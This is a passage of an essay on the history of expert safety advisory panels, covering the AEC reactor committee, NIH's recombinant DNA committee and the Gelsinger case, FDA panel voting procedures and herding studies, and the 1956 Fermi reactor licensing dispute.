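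The committee had planned the new regulator around the AEC's existing regulatory division, so many of the same engineers kept reviewing the same kinds of plant after the split. Their shared training and habits of thought remained, but the commissioners who received the safety panel's letters were no longer responsible for whether nuclear power succeeded.

### Gene research at the NIH

Congress made no such split at NIH, which went on both funding the research and running the RAC.

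Cambridge, Massachusetts, offers a useful comparison. When Harvard planned a high-containment laboratory for recombinant DNA work in 1976, the city council imposed a moratorium and had the city manager choose a review board of residents with no personal or professional interest in the research. According to Park and Thacher, the members included a nurse, a social worker, a businessman, two physicians and an engineer. The original chair, a city health official, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict. The board heard 75 hours of testimony over more than four months and let the research proceed under significantly stricter requirements than NIH's, including monitoring for escaped organisms.

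This is about as close as history comes to the counterfactual that Engstrom asks for. People with nothing to gain from the research heard much of the same evidence and reached the same basic answer, but with more precautions. Those extra precautions suggest that the scientists' panel leaned somewhat towards the researchers, although a cautious board watched by the national press might have added them anyway.

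In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, Walters makes a good case that NIH's control over grants made it a suitable home for the committee in the early years. NIH used that control after Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried in 1980 to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without authorisation. An NIH inquiry found that he had broken the rules, and the director imposed penalties that affected his existing grants and his chances of new ones for three years. A separate regulator without grants to withhold would have needed new legal powers to do as much.

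The committee also met in public and published a large record, so outsiders could see its reasons. It began with strict rules and relaxed them as experiments produced reassuring data, and by about 1982 local institutions had taken over the little oversight that remained. The feared laboratory hazards did not appear, and with hindsight Walters thinks recombinant DNA research posed no unique dangers. This history considerably weakens the charge of capture. Loosening a rule benefits the people who have to obey it, but the change doesn't move policy away from the public interest if the evidence also supports it.

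However, the arrangement depended heavily on the director. Fredrickson estimated that he spent at least half his time on recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1978. He met the committee regularly and, in Walters's account, left it completely independent. Nothing obliged his successors to do the same. By the 1990s the committee's work had also moved from bacteria in laboratories to gene transfer into patients, so the people at risk were no longer mainly the researchers.

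### The 1992 exemption

In 1992 Ivor Royston, a cancer researcher in San Diego, wanted to treat a 51-year-old woman dying of a brain tumour. He planned to alter some of her tumour cells so that they produced interleukin-2, a protein that stimulates the immune system, and then inject them under her skin. The RAC had deferred an earlier proposal of his in 1991 and asked for more experiments, which he had not provided.

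NIH's *Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee Minutes of Meeting* (1993) records that on 8 October 1992 Tom Harkin, a senator from the patient's home state of Iowa, wrote to the NIH director, Bernadine Healy, asking NIH to give timely consideration to requests for gene therapy on compassionate grounds. Healy replied that no procedure existed. The RAC discussed the question on 4 December but made no formal recommendation. NIH staff then suggested another trial, which the family declined, partly because it required more surgery.

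On 28 December the FDA allowed the treatment for this one patient, and Healy approved it the same day without sending it to the RAC. Her deputy described the decision as "non-precedent setting" in a letter quoted by the Pink Sheet, a drug-industry newsletter. Treatment began on 4 January 1993.

Healy called the committee together ten days later and defended the decision on several grounds. Other treatments had failed, and doctors expected the patient to live less than two months. The RAC met only four times a year and could not legally meet without public notice. NIH cancer specialists had examined the safety data, and the FDA had reached its own decision. Healy also argued that treating one patient was not research, so the case arguably fell outside the committee's remit. Nancy Buc, a lawyer on the RAC, agreed that Healy had the authority, saying that "advisory committees advise and governments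 govern," according to the minutes.

Other members were angry. Donald Krogstad, a physician, said the protocol had serious scientific and medical shortcomings. Royston acknowledged that he had sent the FDA safety data that the RAC had never seen, and the FDA's representative said she was not free to discuss it. Alexander Capron, a law professor, raised the most important objection. He argued that if researchers could choose between a slow public review and a quick private one, those with strong proposals would go to the RAC and those with weak ones would go private, so the committee would never see the cases that most needed its attention.

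There was also a political worry. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Compassionate Approvals’ for Unproven Gene Therapies OKd* reported that Harkin chaired the subcommittee that funds NIH and that a relative of the patient had worked on his campaign. The patient's husband told the RAC that Harkin had offered help and made no threat. Nothing in the record shows that Healy acted out of fear for the budget. But NIH had to stay on good terms with the people who controlled its funding, and an outsider could not tell whether a request from the senator had received ordinary treatment.

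The RAC then voted 9 to 3, with one abstention, to let NIH review urgent requests internally. NIH had to use the same criteria as the RAC, consult RAC members where possible and report back afterwards. A proposal that the committee had already put off would not qualify unless the researcher had significantly changed it. The policy was sensible and answered part of Capron's objection, but BioWorld, a biotechnology news service, reported the vote as approval of Healy's action.

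The exemption doesn't fit the strict definition of capture. It happened once, and a dying patient's family, a senator and one research team pushed for it, with no sign of an industry campaign. But it did show that the RAC reviewed only the trials the director sent it, much as FDA panels review only the drugs the agency chooses.

### The RAC loses its power to approve trials

In the next few years NIH withdrew from routine review of gene-therapy trials. The RAC then had 14 independent scientists and nine public representatives, according to Brown's *Zooming Through Review*. NIH's new director, Harold Varmus, appointed a group of outside experts, which endorsed the withdrawal in December 1995. In 1996 he proposed to abolish the RAC. Many objected, including the American Society for Microbiology, and Varmus kept the committee in a reduced form. In 1997 NIH formally ended the requirement that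 the RAC approve each trial. RAC members could still discuss unusual trials in public, but the only federal approval a trial now needed was the FDA's.

In 1993, Healy had described the RAC's mandate as protecting the public and providing a process for public comment. By that standard the change was a loss, because the FDA reviewed proposed trials behind closed doors. The argument for the change was that the FDA had built up expertise in gene therapy and that researchers were going through the same review twice. Henry Miller, an FDA official, had told the RAC in 1993 that gene therapy trials faced four layers of approval and inevitable delays.

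Many researchers wanted faster approvals, so they had a motive to weaken the committee. But a major society of scientists fought to save it, which counts against the view that the profession engineered its decline. Duplication explains the decline at least as well as capture does.

### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

In December 1995, the RAC considered one of the last trials that needed its approval. According to the committee's agenda, members also discussed the outside experts' report on their future at that meeting. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania wanted to treat a rare liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood, using a weakened cold virus to carry a working gene into the liver. The trial tested only safety, at rising doses, so the participants could not expect to benefit.

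Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case* describes a long discussion in which some RAC members questioned the experiment. The researchers planned to enrol adults with a mild form of the disease, although dying infants had more to gain, because a healthy adult could give informed consent. They also planned to put large amounts of virus directly into the liver's blood supply. One reviewer thought an ordinary vein would be more acceptable. The researchers agreed to the change, and the RAC approved the trial by 12 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions.

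When the FDA approved the trial in 1997, it asked the researchers to return to the original route and deliver the virus straight to the liver. The virus would travel there anyway, and direct delivery might keep it out of other organs. The argument was reasonable, and the RAC might have accepted it, but nobody told the committee that the researchers and the FDA had privately reversed the main concession it had won.

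On 13 September 1999, Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old whose disease was generally under control, received 38 trillion virus particles through an artery to the liver. He died four days later from a massive immune reaction. An NIH report suggested that the virus had quickly filled the available sites in the liver and spilled into other organs. The FDA's route through the artery was meant to prevent that spread. Infusion through a vein might not have saved him either, because the dose was so high.

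Investigators found failures that mattered more than the route. Gelsinger's liver function on the day of the infusion was below the trial's own minimum. Earlier participants had suffered liver damage serious enough that the researchers should have stopped the trial and told the FDA at once. The researchers had also not promptly reported that some monkeys had died at a dose about 15 times higher, and they had not tightened the entry criteria as they had agreed.

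James Wilson, who led the university's gene-therapy institute and sponsored the trial, had helped to found Genovo, a company with the rights to market his discoveries. Wilson and his immediate family held 30% of it and the university 3.2%. Genovo paid the institute more than $4 million a year and, with NIH, was a major funder of the research. A university committee had examined the arrangement in 1995. It made Wilson's shares non-voting and kept him off the company's scientific board, but let him keep the shares and work on the trial. Participants learned from one sentence in the consent form, which gave no amounts, that the university, Wilson and Genovo had a financial interest in success.

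In 2000 another company agreed to buy Genovo in a stock deal worth about $13.5 million to Wilson and about $1.4 million to the university, though the stock later fell sharply. Wilson said money had played no part in any clinical decision, and the university said he had no role in recruiting or treating patients. But he had helped to design the trial, develop the virus and analyse the results. In 2005 the university and a partner hospital in Washington each paid the government just over $500,000 to settle civil charges. Wilson accepted restrictions on research with patients until 2010, and none of the three admitted the allegations.

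The RAC's weakness isn't enough to explain the death. The committee had approved the trial while it still had the power to refuse, and it couldn't have known about monkey deaths that the researchers were slow to report even to the FDA. Its reservations about the choice of relatively healthy patients and the dose of virus to the liver did prove well founded. A rule that sent major changes back to the public committee would have given its members another chance to press those concerns.

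### After Gelsinger

The RAC discussed Gelsinger's death at a public meeting in December 1999. His father, Paul, had defended the researchers until then. At the meeting he learned that gene transfer had never been shown to work in people, which he could not have learned from the FDA because its files were confidential. He decided that the researchers had misled him and his son, and later sued.

NIH and the FDA reminded researchers to report harm to participants, and NIH soon received nearly 700 reports, some about deaths before Gelsinger's. NIH had funded much of this field and run its public committee without knowing how often patients were harmed. The two agencies tightened their monitoring and in 2004 opened a public database of gene-transfer trials.

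The committee kept discussing unusual trials for almost two more decades. In April 2019 NIH ended its review of individual gene-transfer trials because it judged that the FDA and local boards already covered them. It turned the RAC into the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee, which advises on scientific, safety and ethical questions about new biotechnologies.

In 1993, Peter Geiduschek, a biologist on the RAC, told colleagues that a national public committee on gene therapy had "a natural time limit". By 2019 the FDA had approved several gene therapies, and few people still thought the whole field needed special treatment. Walters proposed in 2000 that committees of this kind report to a cabinet secretary or an independent agency, so that their advice would no longer go to the agency funding the research. NIH kept the RAC's successor within NIH, reporting to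 the NIH director.

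## How was disagreement inside a panel recorded, and did the procedure shape it?

The RAC voted 12 to 1, with 4 abstentions, to approve the trial in which Jesse Gelsinger later died. The NIH director could see from the tally that five of the 17 members had not voted for approval, but not what worried them or how much. Other panels have recorded disagreement in more detail. A panel's voting method can also affect how much disagreement members express, which is why the FDA changed its method in 2007.

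### Ways to record a dissent

FDA advisory committee members vote on the record. Under FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), officials should have the members' names and votes read aloud shortly after the vote, and members may then explain their votes. The agency ruled out secret ballots because each expert's opinion should be "clearly understood and identified with that expert".

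The FDA's roll-call vote picks up mild doubts that panel members would not bother to write down, but they explain their votes only briefly. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, compared the FDA's transcripts with the long written opinions of the US Supreme Court. Many FDA panel members gave no reason for their vote. Those who did usually mentioned one consideration without explaining why it outweighed the others. Anyone who wants the full reasoning has to look for it in a transcript of 300 to 500 pages.

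Urfalino and Costa use a distinction from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham to explain why a secret ballot would do little to prevent drug-company influence. A doctor who fears that a company will drop her from its next trial can vote freely if nobody learns her choice. But a doctor who owns the company's shares gains from approval whether or not her vote is public, so secrecy would only hide the connection. The FDA and its critics both worry mainly about interests that panel members share with companies, which favours open votes.

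The joint letters of the ACRS, the reactor committee, contain no vote tally, but a member who disagrees can add signed remarks, which the committee prints with the letter. Because the member has to write out and sign a technical argument, the Commission usually learns more from these remarks than it would from a bare "no" vote. But a member who added nothing may have agreed completely, or may have had doubts that didn't seem worth the effort of writing up.

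Many of the committee's reservations go into the letter itself, but they can still go unaddressed. In 1966 the ACRS reviewed Indian Point 2, a reactor planned north of New York City. It asked for more flow capacity in the emergency core cooling systems and wanted to review the final design before the utility made "irrevocable commitments" to build it. The licensing board noted that the committee had not raised this concern in earlier reports. It allowed construction anyway, reasoning that applicants usually keep the ACRS informed and that the AEC would surely agree to the request. Conway (1967), the executive director of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, forwarded to the AEC a letter from Elizabeth Hogan, a critic of nuclear power, who asked whether anyone had really committed to meeting the request.

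A judge who disagrees with the rest of a licensing board writes a dissent, which the losing party can use in an appeal. In February 2005 a board ruled by two to one that a military jet was very unlikely to crash into a proposed store for spent nuclear fuel in Skull Valley, Utah, and release radiation. Peter Lam, a technical judge, dissented. The Commission sided with the majority and authorised the licence that September.

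The European Medicines Agency's committee on human medicines must try to reach consensus. If it fails, EU law requires its opinion to include the majority's position and any "divergent positions", with the grounds for each. Dissenters sign their positions, and the agency publishes them with its assessment of the drug. Outsiders can therefore read the arguments of named experts, but they can't watch the debate because the committee meets in private.

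Staff who prepare a panel's evidence may also disagree with their own agency's leaders, as FDA reviewers sometimes have. At the NRC, any employee can file a "differing professional opinion" against the agency's position on a technical question. A small panel of colleagues, one of whom the employee can help choose, reviews the opinion and reports to a senior manager, whose decision the employee can appeal. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used this procedure to argue that nearby earthquake faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for. The Associated Press made his objection public in August 2014, and the agency rejected it.

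| Method | Who gives an opinion | What the public sees | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA roll-call | Every voting member | Names, votes and short spoken reasons, usually the same day | The full reasoning behind a vote |
| ACRS additional remarks | Members who choose to write | Signed remarks printed with the committee's letter | Mild doubts, and the views of members who stay silent |
| Licensing board dissent | A judge in the minority | A signed opinion published with the decision | Points the judges settled while drafting |
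| EMA divergent positions | Members who don't accept the majority's view | Signed reasons in the published assessment | The debate itself |
| NRC differing professional opinion | Any employee who objects | Sometimes nothing until the case is over | Staff who fear for their careers |

### Why the FDA stopped voting in turn

Until the middle of 2007, FDA panel members voted one after another. The chair picked someone to start, and each member gave their name, their vote and sometimes an explanation. When a panel voted this way on the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, the chair called first on Dr Katona, who replied: "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

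From 1 August 2007, FDA panel members voted at the same time and then each explained their vote. The FDA worried that when members voted in turn, early votes could create "momentum" that influenced later ones, perhaps without the voters noticing, and that a passionate audience in the room might make this worse. It also worried that one member's comments could change how the next understood the question.

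The FDA published its draft guidance that November, after practice had changed. According to Pink Sheet's *FDA advisory committee changes* (2007), members could raise their hands, hold up cards or write on ballots. In December, members reviewing a heart drug found small electronic voting devices beside their microphones, though Pink Sheet's *Stand Up and Be Counted* joked that not everyone had heard about the change. In *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees*, Urfalino and Costa (2015) call the new method "secret-public" because members cannot see each other's votes while voting, but everyone can see them afterwards.

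Under the old method, officials also often counted a spoken "yes, but" as a plain "yes", a fault that got less attention. In February 2005 the joint panel on COX-2 painkillers, whose members' consulting fees drew criticism, voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could return to the market. Four of the 17 had attached conditions, such as limiting approval to a lower dose or to children. Without those four votes, the count would have been 13 to 15. Urfalino and Costa found that almost nobody had noticed the conditions.

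At a November 2006 meeting on Celebrex for children with arthritis, the chair treated similar opinions differently. One member asked to vote yes for short-term use and no for long-term use. The chair insisted on one answer, and the member voted no. Four others said yes, but only for the period or comparison that the trial had studied, and officials counted all four as yes. The official result was 8 to 7 against, with one abstention. If the chair had treated those four like the first member and they had also voted no, the result would have been 12 to 3 against.

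The new method prevents this by forcing members to choose between yes, no and abstaining. But it also makes them simplify opinions that may be sensibly conditional. In 1992, an expert committee on the FDA's panels had considered a scale from one to nine, which would have shown how strongly members felt. It found the idea intriguing but too novel to recommend.

### How copying spreads a mistake

A simple model shows why voting in turn worried the FDA. Suppose thirteen members must decide whether a drug is safe, and both answers seem equally likely before they see the evidence. Each member has a 70% chance of privately reaching the right answer, and their errors are independent. They vote in turn without discussion. Each knows that her colleagues' judgement is as good as her own, and follows her own view whenever the opinions she knows of are evenly split.

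The first member votes for what she privately believes. If the second disagrees, he knows of one opinion on each side, so he votes for his own view. But if the first two agree, the third member votes with them even if she privately disagrees, because their two opinions outweigh her one. Her vote therefore gives later members no new information. They are in the same position she was, so the first two votes settle the result.

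The first two members are both right 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). In the other 42% of cases they split, and the third member starts over with the same odds. The chance that the group eventually settles on the wrong answer is therefore 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or 15.5%. With thirteen members, there is a small chance that six pairs in a row split and the last member decides, which raises the figure to 15.6%, or about 16%.

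If all thirteen members vote at once, nobody can copy another member's vote, and the panel is wrong only if at least seven members are wrong, which happens 6.2% of the time.

Voting in turn also makes the panel look more certain than it is. In this model, 58% of votes taken in turn end 13 to 0, and about one in six of those is wrong because the result reflects the judgement of only two people. When everyone votes at once, only about 1% of votes are unanimous, but those are almost certainly right.

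The assumption that every member is equally able matters because a member who barely understands the statistics may improve the panel's advice by following a colleague who does. Independence also matters. If all thirteen members have read the same misleading trial report, they may share a mistake that simultaneous voting will not correct.

### What changed after 2007

How much members copied each other is harder to establish. Newham and Midjord (2021) analysed 10,466 votes on 813 questions about new drugs between 1996 and 2014 in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*. Members were unanimous on 48% of questions when they voted in turn and on 29% when they voted at the same time. That gap alone can't prove copying, because panels were also changing in other ways around 2007.

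Newham and Midjord therefore built a statistical model in which some members rely only on their own judgement and others also take account of the votes they have heard. The simultaneous votes show how often members agree when they can't copy each other, which helps to separate copying from honest agreement. The researchers estimated that about half of members were open to influence. But only about 9% of the votes cast in turn, roughly one on a panel of eleven, were "herd votes", which the member would have cast the other way without hearing the others. Usually the earlier votes matched the member's own view or were too evenly divided to change it.

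Temporary members, whom the FDA invites for a particular meeting, were more open to influence than regular members (55% compared with 38%). They often include specialists in the disease under review, so a panel may lose some of the expertise it most wanted. Patient representatives were the least open to influence, at 32%, though that estimate is imprecise.

Newham and Midjord also estimated that a member's private judgement was wrong about 20% of the time. With an error rate of 20% instead of 30% in the example above, the panel errs 5.9% of the time when members vote in turn and 0.7% when they vote at the same time. The real difference was probably smaller, since about half of members didn't copy at all.

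The transcripts contain a few clear cases of members influencing one another's votes. In 2003 a member voting on the safety of a lung drug said he thought everyone's answer should be no, then voted yes "to go along with what I have heard here so far". In 2005 the joint panel had to vote again on the painkiller Bextra because two answers had been unclear. By then a member had protested about the number of abstentions, and ten people changed their votes. Urfalino and Costa found only five other changed votes in the meetings they studied. Two followed comments that colleagues had attached to their votes, and three followed further discussion, so members may have been influenced more by their colleagues' arguments than by their votes.

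The before-and-after comparison is less conclusive. Unanimous results fell from 45% of votes (17 of 38) to 36% (30 of 83), a gap that could easily be chance. Abstentions rose more clearly, from 0.5% of individual votes (4 of 737) to 4.1% (51 of 1,236). Some members who would once have voted yes with reservations may now abstain.

Most of this research is about the vote, but members spend far longer in discussion. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compares transcripts of 563 FDA meetings from 1999 to 2016. The researchers argue that members who must vote before hearing their colleagues' votes have more reason to ask beforehand what they think. After the switch to simultaneous voting, the share of questions that members put to named colleagues rose from 8.0% to 9.9%, and speaking time became more equal. Discussions also covered a wider range of topics, which the researchers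 measured by how far apart in meaning the words in a transcript were. They attribute about half of the fall in unanimity to these broader discussions.

The advice may have improved too. Companies or the FDA later withdrew 6 of the 70 drugs that were recommended by a panel and approved before the change, and 5 of the 145 recommended and approved after it. Of the drugs that went on sale without a boxed warning, the FDA's strongest label warning, 14 of 43 from before the change later received one, compared with 6 of 68 from after it. Panels did not become stricter, since they recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it.

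It is hard to credit the voting method alone, because every committee switched at once, leaving no comparison group, and the FDA tightened its conflict rules in the same period. The researchers adjusted their analysis of unanimity and discussion for changes in membership and conflicts, but the figures on withdrawals and warnings are raw counts. Drugs approved later had also been on sale for less time, so some of their problems may not have been found yet.

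The order in which panel members speak may also affect their votes, even when everyone votes at once. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* covers meetings of the FDA's heart-device panel from 1997 to 2005. Members whose seats meant that they spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, including at meetings with simultaneous voting. This is the opposite of what would happen if members copied earlier speakers, but the study left out unanimous votes, where copying would be hardest to see.

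Some officials have questioned whether panels should vote on a drug's approval. In February 2023 Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner, said that committees did not exist to produce "gladiator votes". Worst Pills, Best Pills, the consumer newsletter, argued for keeping votes and perhaps adding more. *FDA officials argue for retaining advisory committee votes* (Eglovitch, 2024) reported that FDA officials at an industry conference a year later also wanted to keep them, because votes made a committee's deliberations clearer. A larger threat to voting is that panels seldom meet. The investment bank Jefferies counted only seven occasions in 2025 when the FDA either followed or rejected its advisers, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*.

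### The emergency cooling hearings

The most consequential dissent in American reactor safety came from laboratory scientists who had no vote but whose testimony led the AEC to tighten its emergency cooling standards. A reactor core keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, emergency systems have to flood the core before the metal tubes around the fuel overheat and fail. The ACRS had worried about these systems at Indian Point 2 in 1966. By 1971 the AEC still had little direct evidence that they would work and relied on computer calculations. Its interim standard required utilities to show that the tubes would stay below 2,300°F (1,260°C).

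In June 1971 two AEC engineers, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, warned in an internal memo that nobody could predict the systems' performance well enough to provide a clear basis for licensing. The agency adopted the interim standard anyway. No panel published their objection, and no procedure obliged the agency to answer it in public.

Citizens' groups then challenged the standard in one licensing case after another, and the AEC combined the disputes into a single national hearing that ran from January 1972 into 1973. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of researchers critical of the AEC's safety work, supplied much of the technical case against the standard, and the AEC's regulatory staff defended it. The groups' lawyers questioned researchers from the Oak Ridge and Idaho laboratories, who had run the experiments the staff relied on, and drew out their doubts.

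The testimony led to changes slowly. In May 1973 the AEC moved safety research out of the division that developed reactors. On 28 December 1973, almost two years after the hearing opened, it lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F (1,204°C), limited how much of the metal could oxidise and set stricter rules for the calculations, though the critics had wanted much more.

Larger tests in Idaho from the late 1970s suggested that emergency cooling worked better than the 1973 rule assumed, and in 1988 the NRC allowed utilities to use more realistic calculations. The dissenters could still have been right, because they had said that the evidence in 1972 was too weak to justify the agency's confidence, and the agency did not yet have the Idaho results.

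### The bird-flu vote

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advises the US government on biological research that someone could misuse. In late 2011 it reviewed two papers on H5N1 bird flu, one from Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and one from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin. Both teams had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. The board unanimously recommended that the journals leave out key details, in case someone used them to start a pandemic.

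The government asked the board to consider revised versions at a meeting on 29 and 30 March 2012. This time the members unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's with some further changes.

Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, objected in a letter to NIH dated 12 April. He wrote that officials had chosen an agenda and speakers that were bound to produce this result, and that the members had heard a one-sided account of the risks and benefits. The letter soon reached the press.

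Francis Collins, the NIH director, accepted the majority's advice on 20 April despite the objection. Kawaoka's paper appeared in *Nature* in May and Fouchier's in *Science* in June.

Osterholm may have been right about the agenda, but the board had other reasons to change its mind. The authors had revised their papers, and Fouchier had made clear that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died of it. This could have reassured members even at a balanced meeting.

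Osterholm's complaint still matters because even an accurate count of the 18 votes can't show whether the members heard only one side. In the cooling case, critics of the agency could call their own experts and question its witnesses before it decided. Osterholm could only write a letter two weeks after the vote, when the officials he was criticising already had the answer they needed.

FDA panels have a partial safeguard against a slanted agenda. Under the 2008 guidance, the chair can call a vote on a question the agency did not ask, but should first check with FDA officials that the question is appropriate and would not compromise the conflict-of-interest screening.

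## What happened when the Atomic Energy Commission overruled its reactor panel in 1956?

Before 1957 the AEC decided who could read the advice of its reactor committee, the ACRS. In June 1956 the committee told the AEC that there wasn't enough evidence to show that a reactor planned near Detroit could run safely. The AEC kept the letter from Congress and the state of Michigan and allowed construction two months later. Ten years after the warning, some of the reactor's fuel melted, though the cause was different from the ones the committee had described.

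### The reactor at Lagoona Beach

Walker Cisler, president of the utility Detroit Edison, led the Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC), the group of companies behind the project. The group chose a site on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo, and named the plant after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

The plant was a fast breeder reactor. Most reactors use water or another material to slow the neutrons that split uranium atoms, but a fast reactor does not. Some of its neutrons escape the core into a surrounding blanket of uranium-238 and turn it into plutonium, which can serve as fuel. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961) that the design could make about 1.2 times as much fissionable material as it consumed. Liquid sodium would carry the heat away. Because sodium can burn or explode when it meets air or water, the designers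 added a second sodium loop between the radioactive sodium and the water that made steam.

A reactor's safety depends partly on how it behaves as it heats up. A reactor with a *negative temperature coefficient* tends to steady itself, because extra heat weakens the chain reaction. If the coefficient is positive, heat strengthens the reaction, and power may rise too fast for an operator to control.

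EBR-I, a small experimental breeder reactor in Idaho, had shown a positive coefficient under some conditions. Mazuzan and Walker's *Controlling the Atom*, a history of early nuclear regulation, describes a test of the reactor on 29 November 1955. The scientists knew fuel might melt and planned to shut it down in time, but the operator misunderstood a signal and used a slow shutdown method. Part of the core melted within two seconds. Analysts later blamed fuel rods that had bowed in the heat.

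### The letter of June 1956

The ACRS first reviewed PRDC's plans in June 1955. It thought the site suitable in several respects, including weather and geology. But the company's safety case depended on calculations, and the committee wanted experiments to confirm them before such a reactor ran so close to a populated area.

The members met the company again on 3 June 1956, and three days later their chairman, Rogers McCullough, wrote to the AEC. The committee knew of no facts or calculations showing that the reactor was unsafe, but it lacked the information to be sure that the company could run it at Lagoona Beach "without public hazard". It asked the AEC and the company to find out why EBR-I had become unstable and to show that the new reactor couldn't do the same.

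The committee also worried that if the fuel melted anyway, pieces of the core might fall together, restart the chain reaction and burst the containment building. Nobody knew how violent this could be. In March 1956 a company physicist, Wayne Jens, had calculated that one hypothetical accident would release as much energy as five tons of TNT. The company later designed a steel shield to contain an explosion equal to half a ton of TNT. The Supreme Court noted that this was a larger explosion than any of the expert witnesses thought at all likely.

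The members had all agreed to the letter, but they weren't equally worried. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who led the committee's work on fast reactors, told AEC staff he was about 95% confident that research would settle the questions. He put some colleagues' confidence as low as 50%.

Brooks was one of the optimists, but he saw the lack of a prototype as a serious argument against licensing the plant. He wrote that new technologies always produce surprises, many of them from "apparently trivial detail". Experiments on known problems would not reveal these surprises. Brooks thought the committee should take the most cautious view of the danger, and the AEC should then decide what chance of an accident to accept.

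### A letter the company had and Congress did not

On 28 June 1956 the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House subcommittee that he would attend the ground-breaking on 8 August, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the ACRS's conclusions to the same subcommittee to persuade it to restore research money it had cut. He also told Clinton Anderson, the senator who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, about the conclusions. Anderson later wrote that Murray expected the AEC to ignore the warning.

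Anderson asked for the letter. The AEC's leaders feared that advisers would write less frankly if outsiders could read their advice. Harold Price, the head of the licensing division, added that the letter would mislead people who hadn't followed the discussions between the advisory committee and the staff. The AEC sent Anderson a copy but asked him to keep it confidential, and the Joint Committee returned it. Michigan's governor, G. Mennen Williams, also asked for the letter, but the AEC did not give it to him.

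Price had already given PRDC a copy in mid-June, so the company could read the committee's doubts and prepare a reply, while the governor of the state where it wanted to build could not. Keeping some advice private is reasonable because it lets advisers be frank, but they have at least as much reason to be guarded in front of the company they are reviewing. In October, after learning what Price had done, the commissioners released the letter and told the Joint Committee that their request for confidentiality had been a mistake.

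On 11 July PRDC promised to carry out many of the tests the ACRS wanted. Price's staff agreed with the committee that the evidence was incomplete, but expected the company to solve the problems before it applied to operate the reactor.

The commissioners met on 1 August. Murray asked McCullough whether the committee had changed its view, and McCullough said it had not. Murray then voted against the permit, and Strauss, Willard Libby and Harold Vance voted for it. The fifth commissioner, John von Neumann, was seriously ill. Vance acknowledged that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit at this stage, but he thought the problems were very likely to be solved and did not want to delay an important programme. The AEC's duty to promote nuclear power also gave it a reason to avoid delay. Murray asked for the press release to mention the split vote, and his colleagues refused.

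McCullough did not think the AEC had overruled him. He told the other members a week later that it had "not gone against the advice of the Committee", because it had tied the project to further research. The letter was mainly about operating the reactor, and the AEC had allowed the company only to build it. Brooks had said he didn't know whether the AEC should issue a construction permit. But the AEC let the company commit its money to a site before anyone knew whether it was safe enough for the reactor.

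### The unions and the hearing

Democrats in Congress wanted the government to build power reactors itself, which gave them their own reason to attack the permit. In late July, the House had narrowly rejected their bill to do this. On the day the AEC issued the permit, Anderson and another leading Democrat, Chet Holifield, met a trade-union official to discuss how to fight it. On 31 August, three unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo asked the AEC for a hearing. Walter Reuther, who led the car workers' union, said he wanted the facts made public and would support the plant if it proved safe.

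The hearing ran from January to August 1957. Four members of the ACRS testified that they stood by their letter, but added that research had advanced since they wrote it. The unions struggled to find experts of their own, partly because Price had warned the AEC's consultants in December 1956 that they might break the conflict-of-interest laws if they testified voluntarily. The AEC's general manager later explained that the warning covered only subjects on which they had worked for the agency, but this came too late to help the unions. According to Mazuzan and Walker, no atomic expert testified voluntarily for the unions, and few were willing to risk their careers.

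Construction continued during the hearing, and the AEC signed a contract to give PRDC up to $4.45 million of research, consulting and training. The contract did not promise PRDC a licence, but the unions could reasonably ask how the agency would judge a project it was helping to pay for.

### The law of 1957

Anderson wanted reactor decisions made in the open. He added his proposals to the Price-Anderson Act, which promised government cover for nuclear accidents beyond what private insurers would provide. Reactor manufacturers were threatening to stop work without that cover, so the AEC reluctantly accepted Anderson's additions. President Eisenhower signed the Act on 2 September 1957.

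The Act made the ACRS a statutory committee, so the AEC could no longer abolish it. The committee had to review every application for a power or test reactor and publish its report. The AEC also had to hold a public hearing on each application.

The reactor committee had not asked for this much publicity. In late 1956 its members agreed to let the Joint Committee see several of their reports, but most did not want that to become normal practice. Holifield wanted to go further than Anderson and forbid the AEC to license a reactor after an unfavourable report, but the House rejected his amendment by a wide margin. The AEC could still reject the reactor committee's advice, though Congress had made it harder to do so quietly.

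That November, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wrote a letter about a test reactor that the government's aeronautics research agency wanted to build three miles from Sandusky, Ohio. The agency planned to deliberately test some fuel to destruction. In the letter, *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)* (1957), the members wrote that the agency could operate the reactor without much danger if it restricted its experiments, but that the reactor would be more useful somewhere less populated. They also expected that a few years without accidents, and the military value of the experiments, might create pressure to relax the restrictions.

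One member, Abel Wolman, went further in signed remarks printed with the letter. He recommended against the site and thought it unrealistic to expect anyone to give up important defence experiments because of where the reactor stood. In 1956 Brooks had told the AEC privately how far the members differed. This time anyone could read that a named expert opposed the site, and why. The reactor still went ahead there.

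### The Supreme Court ruling

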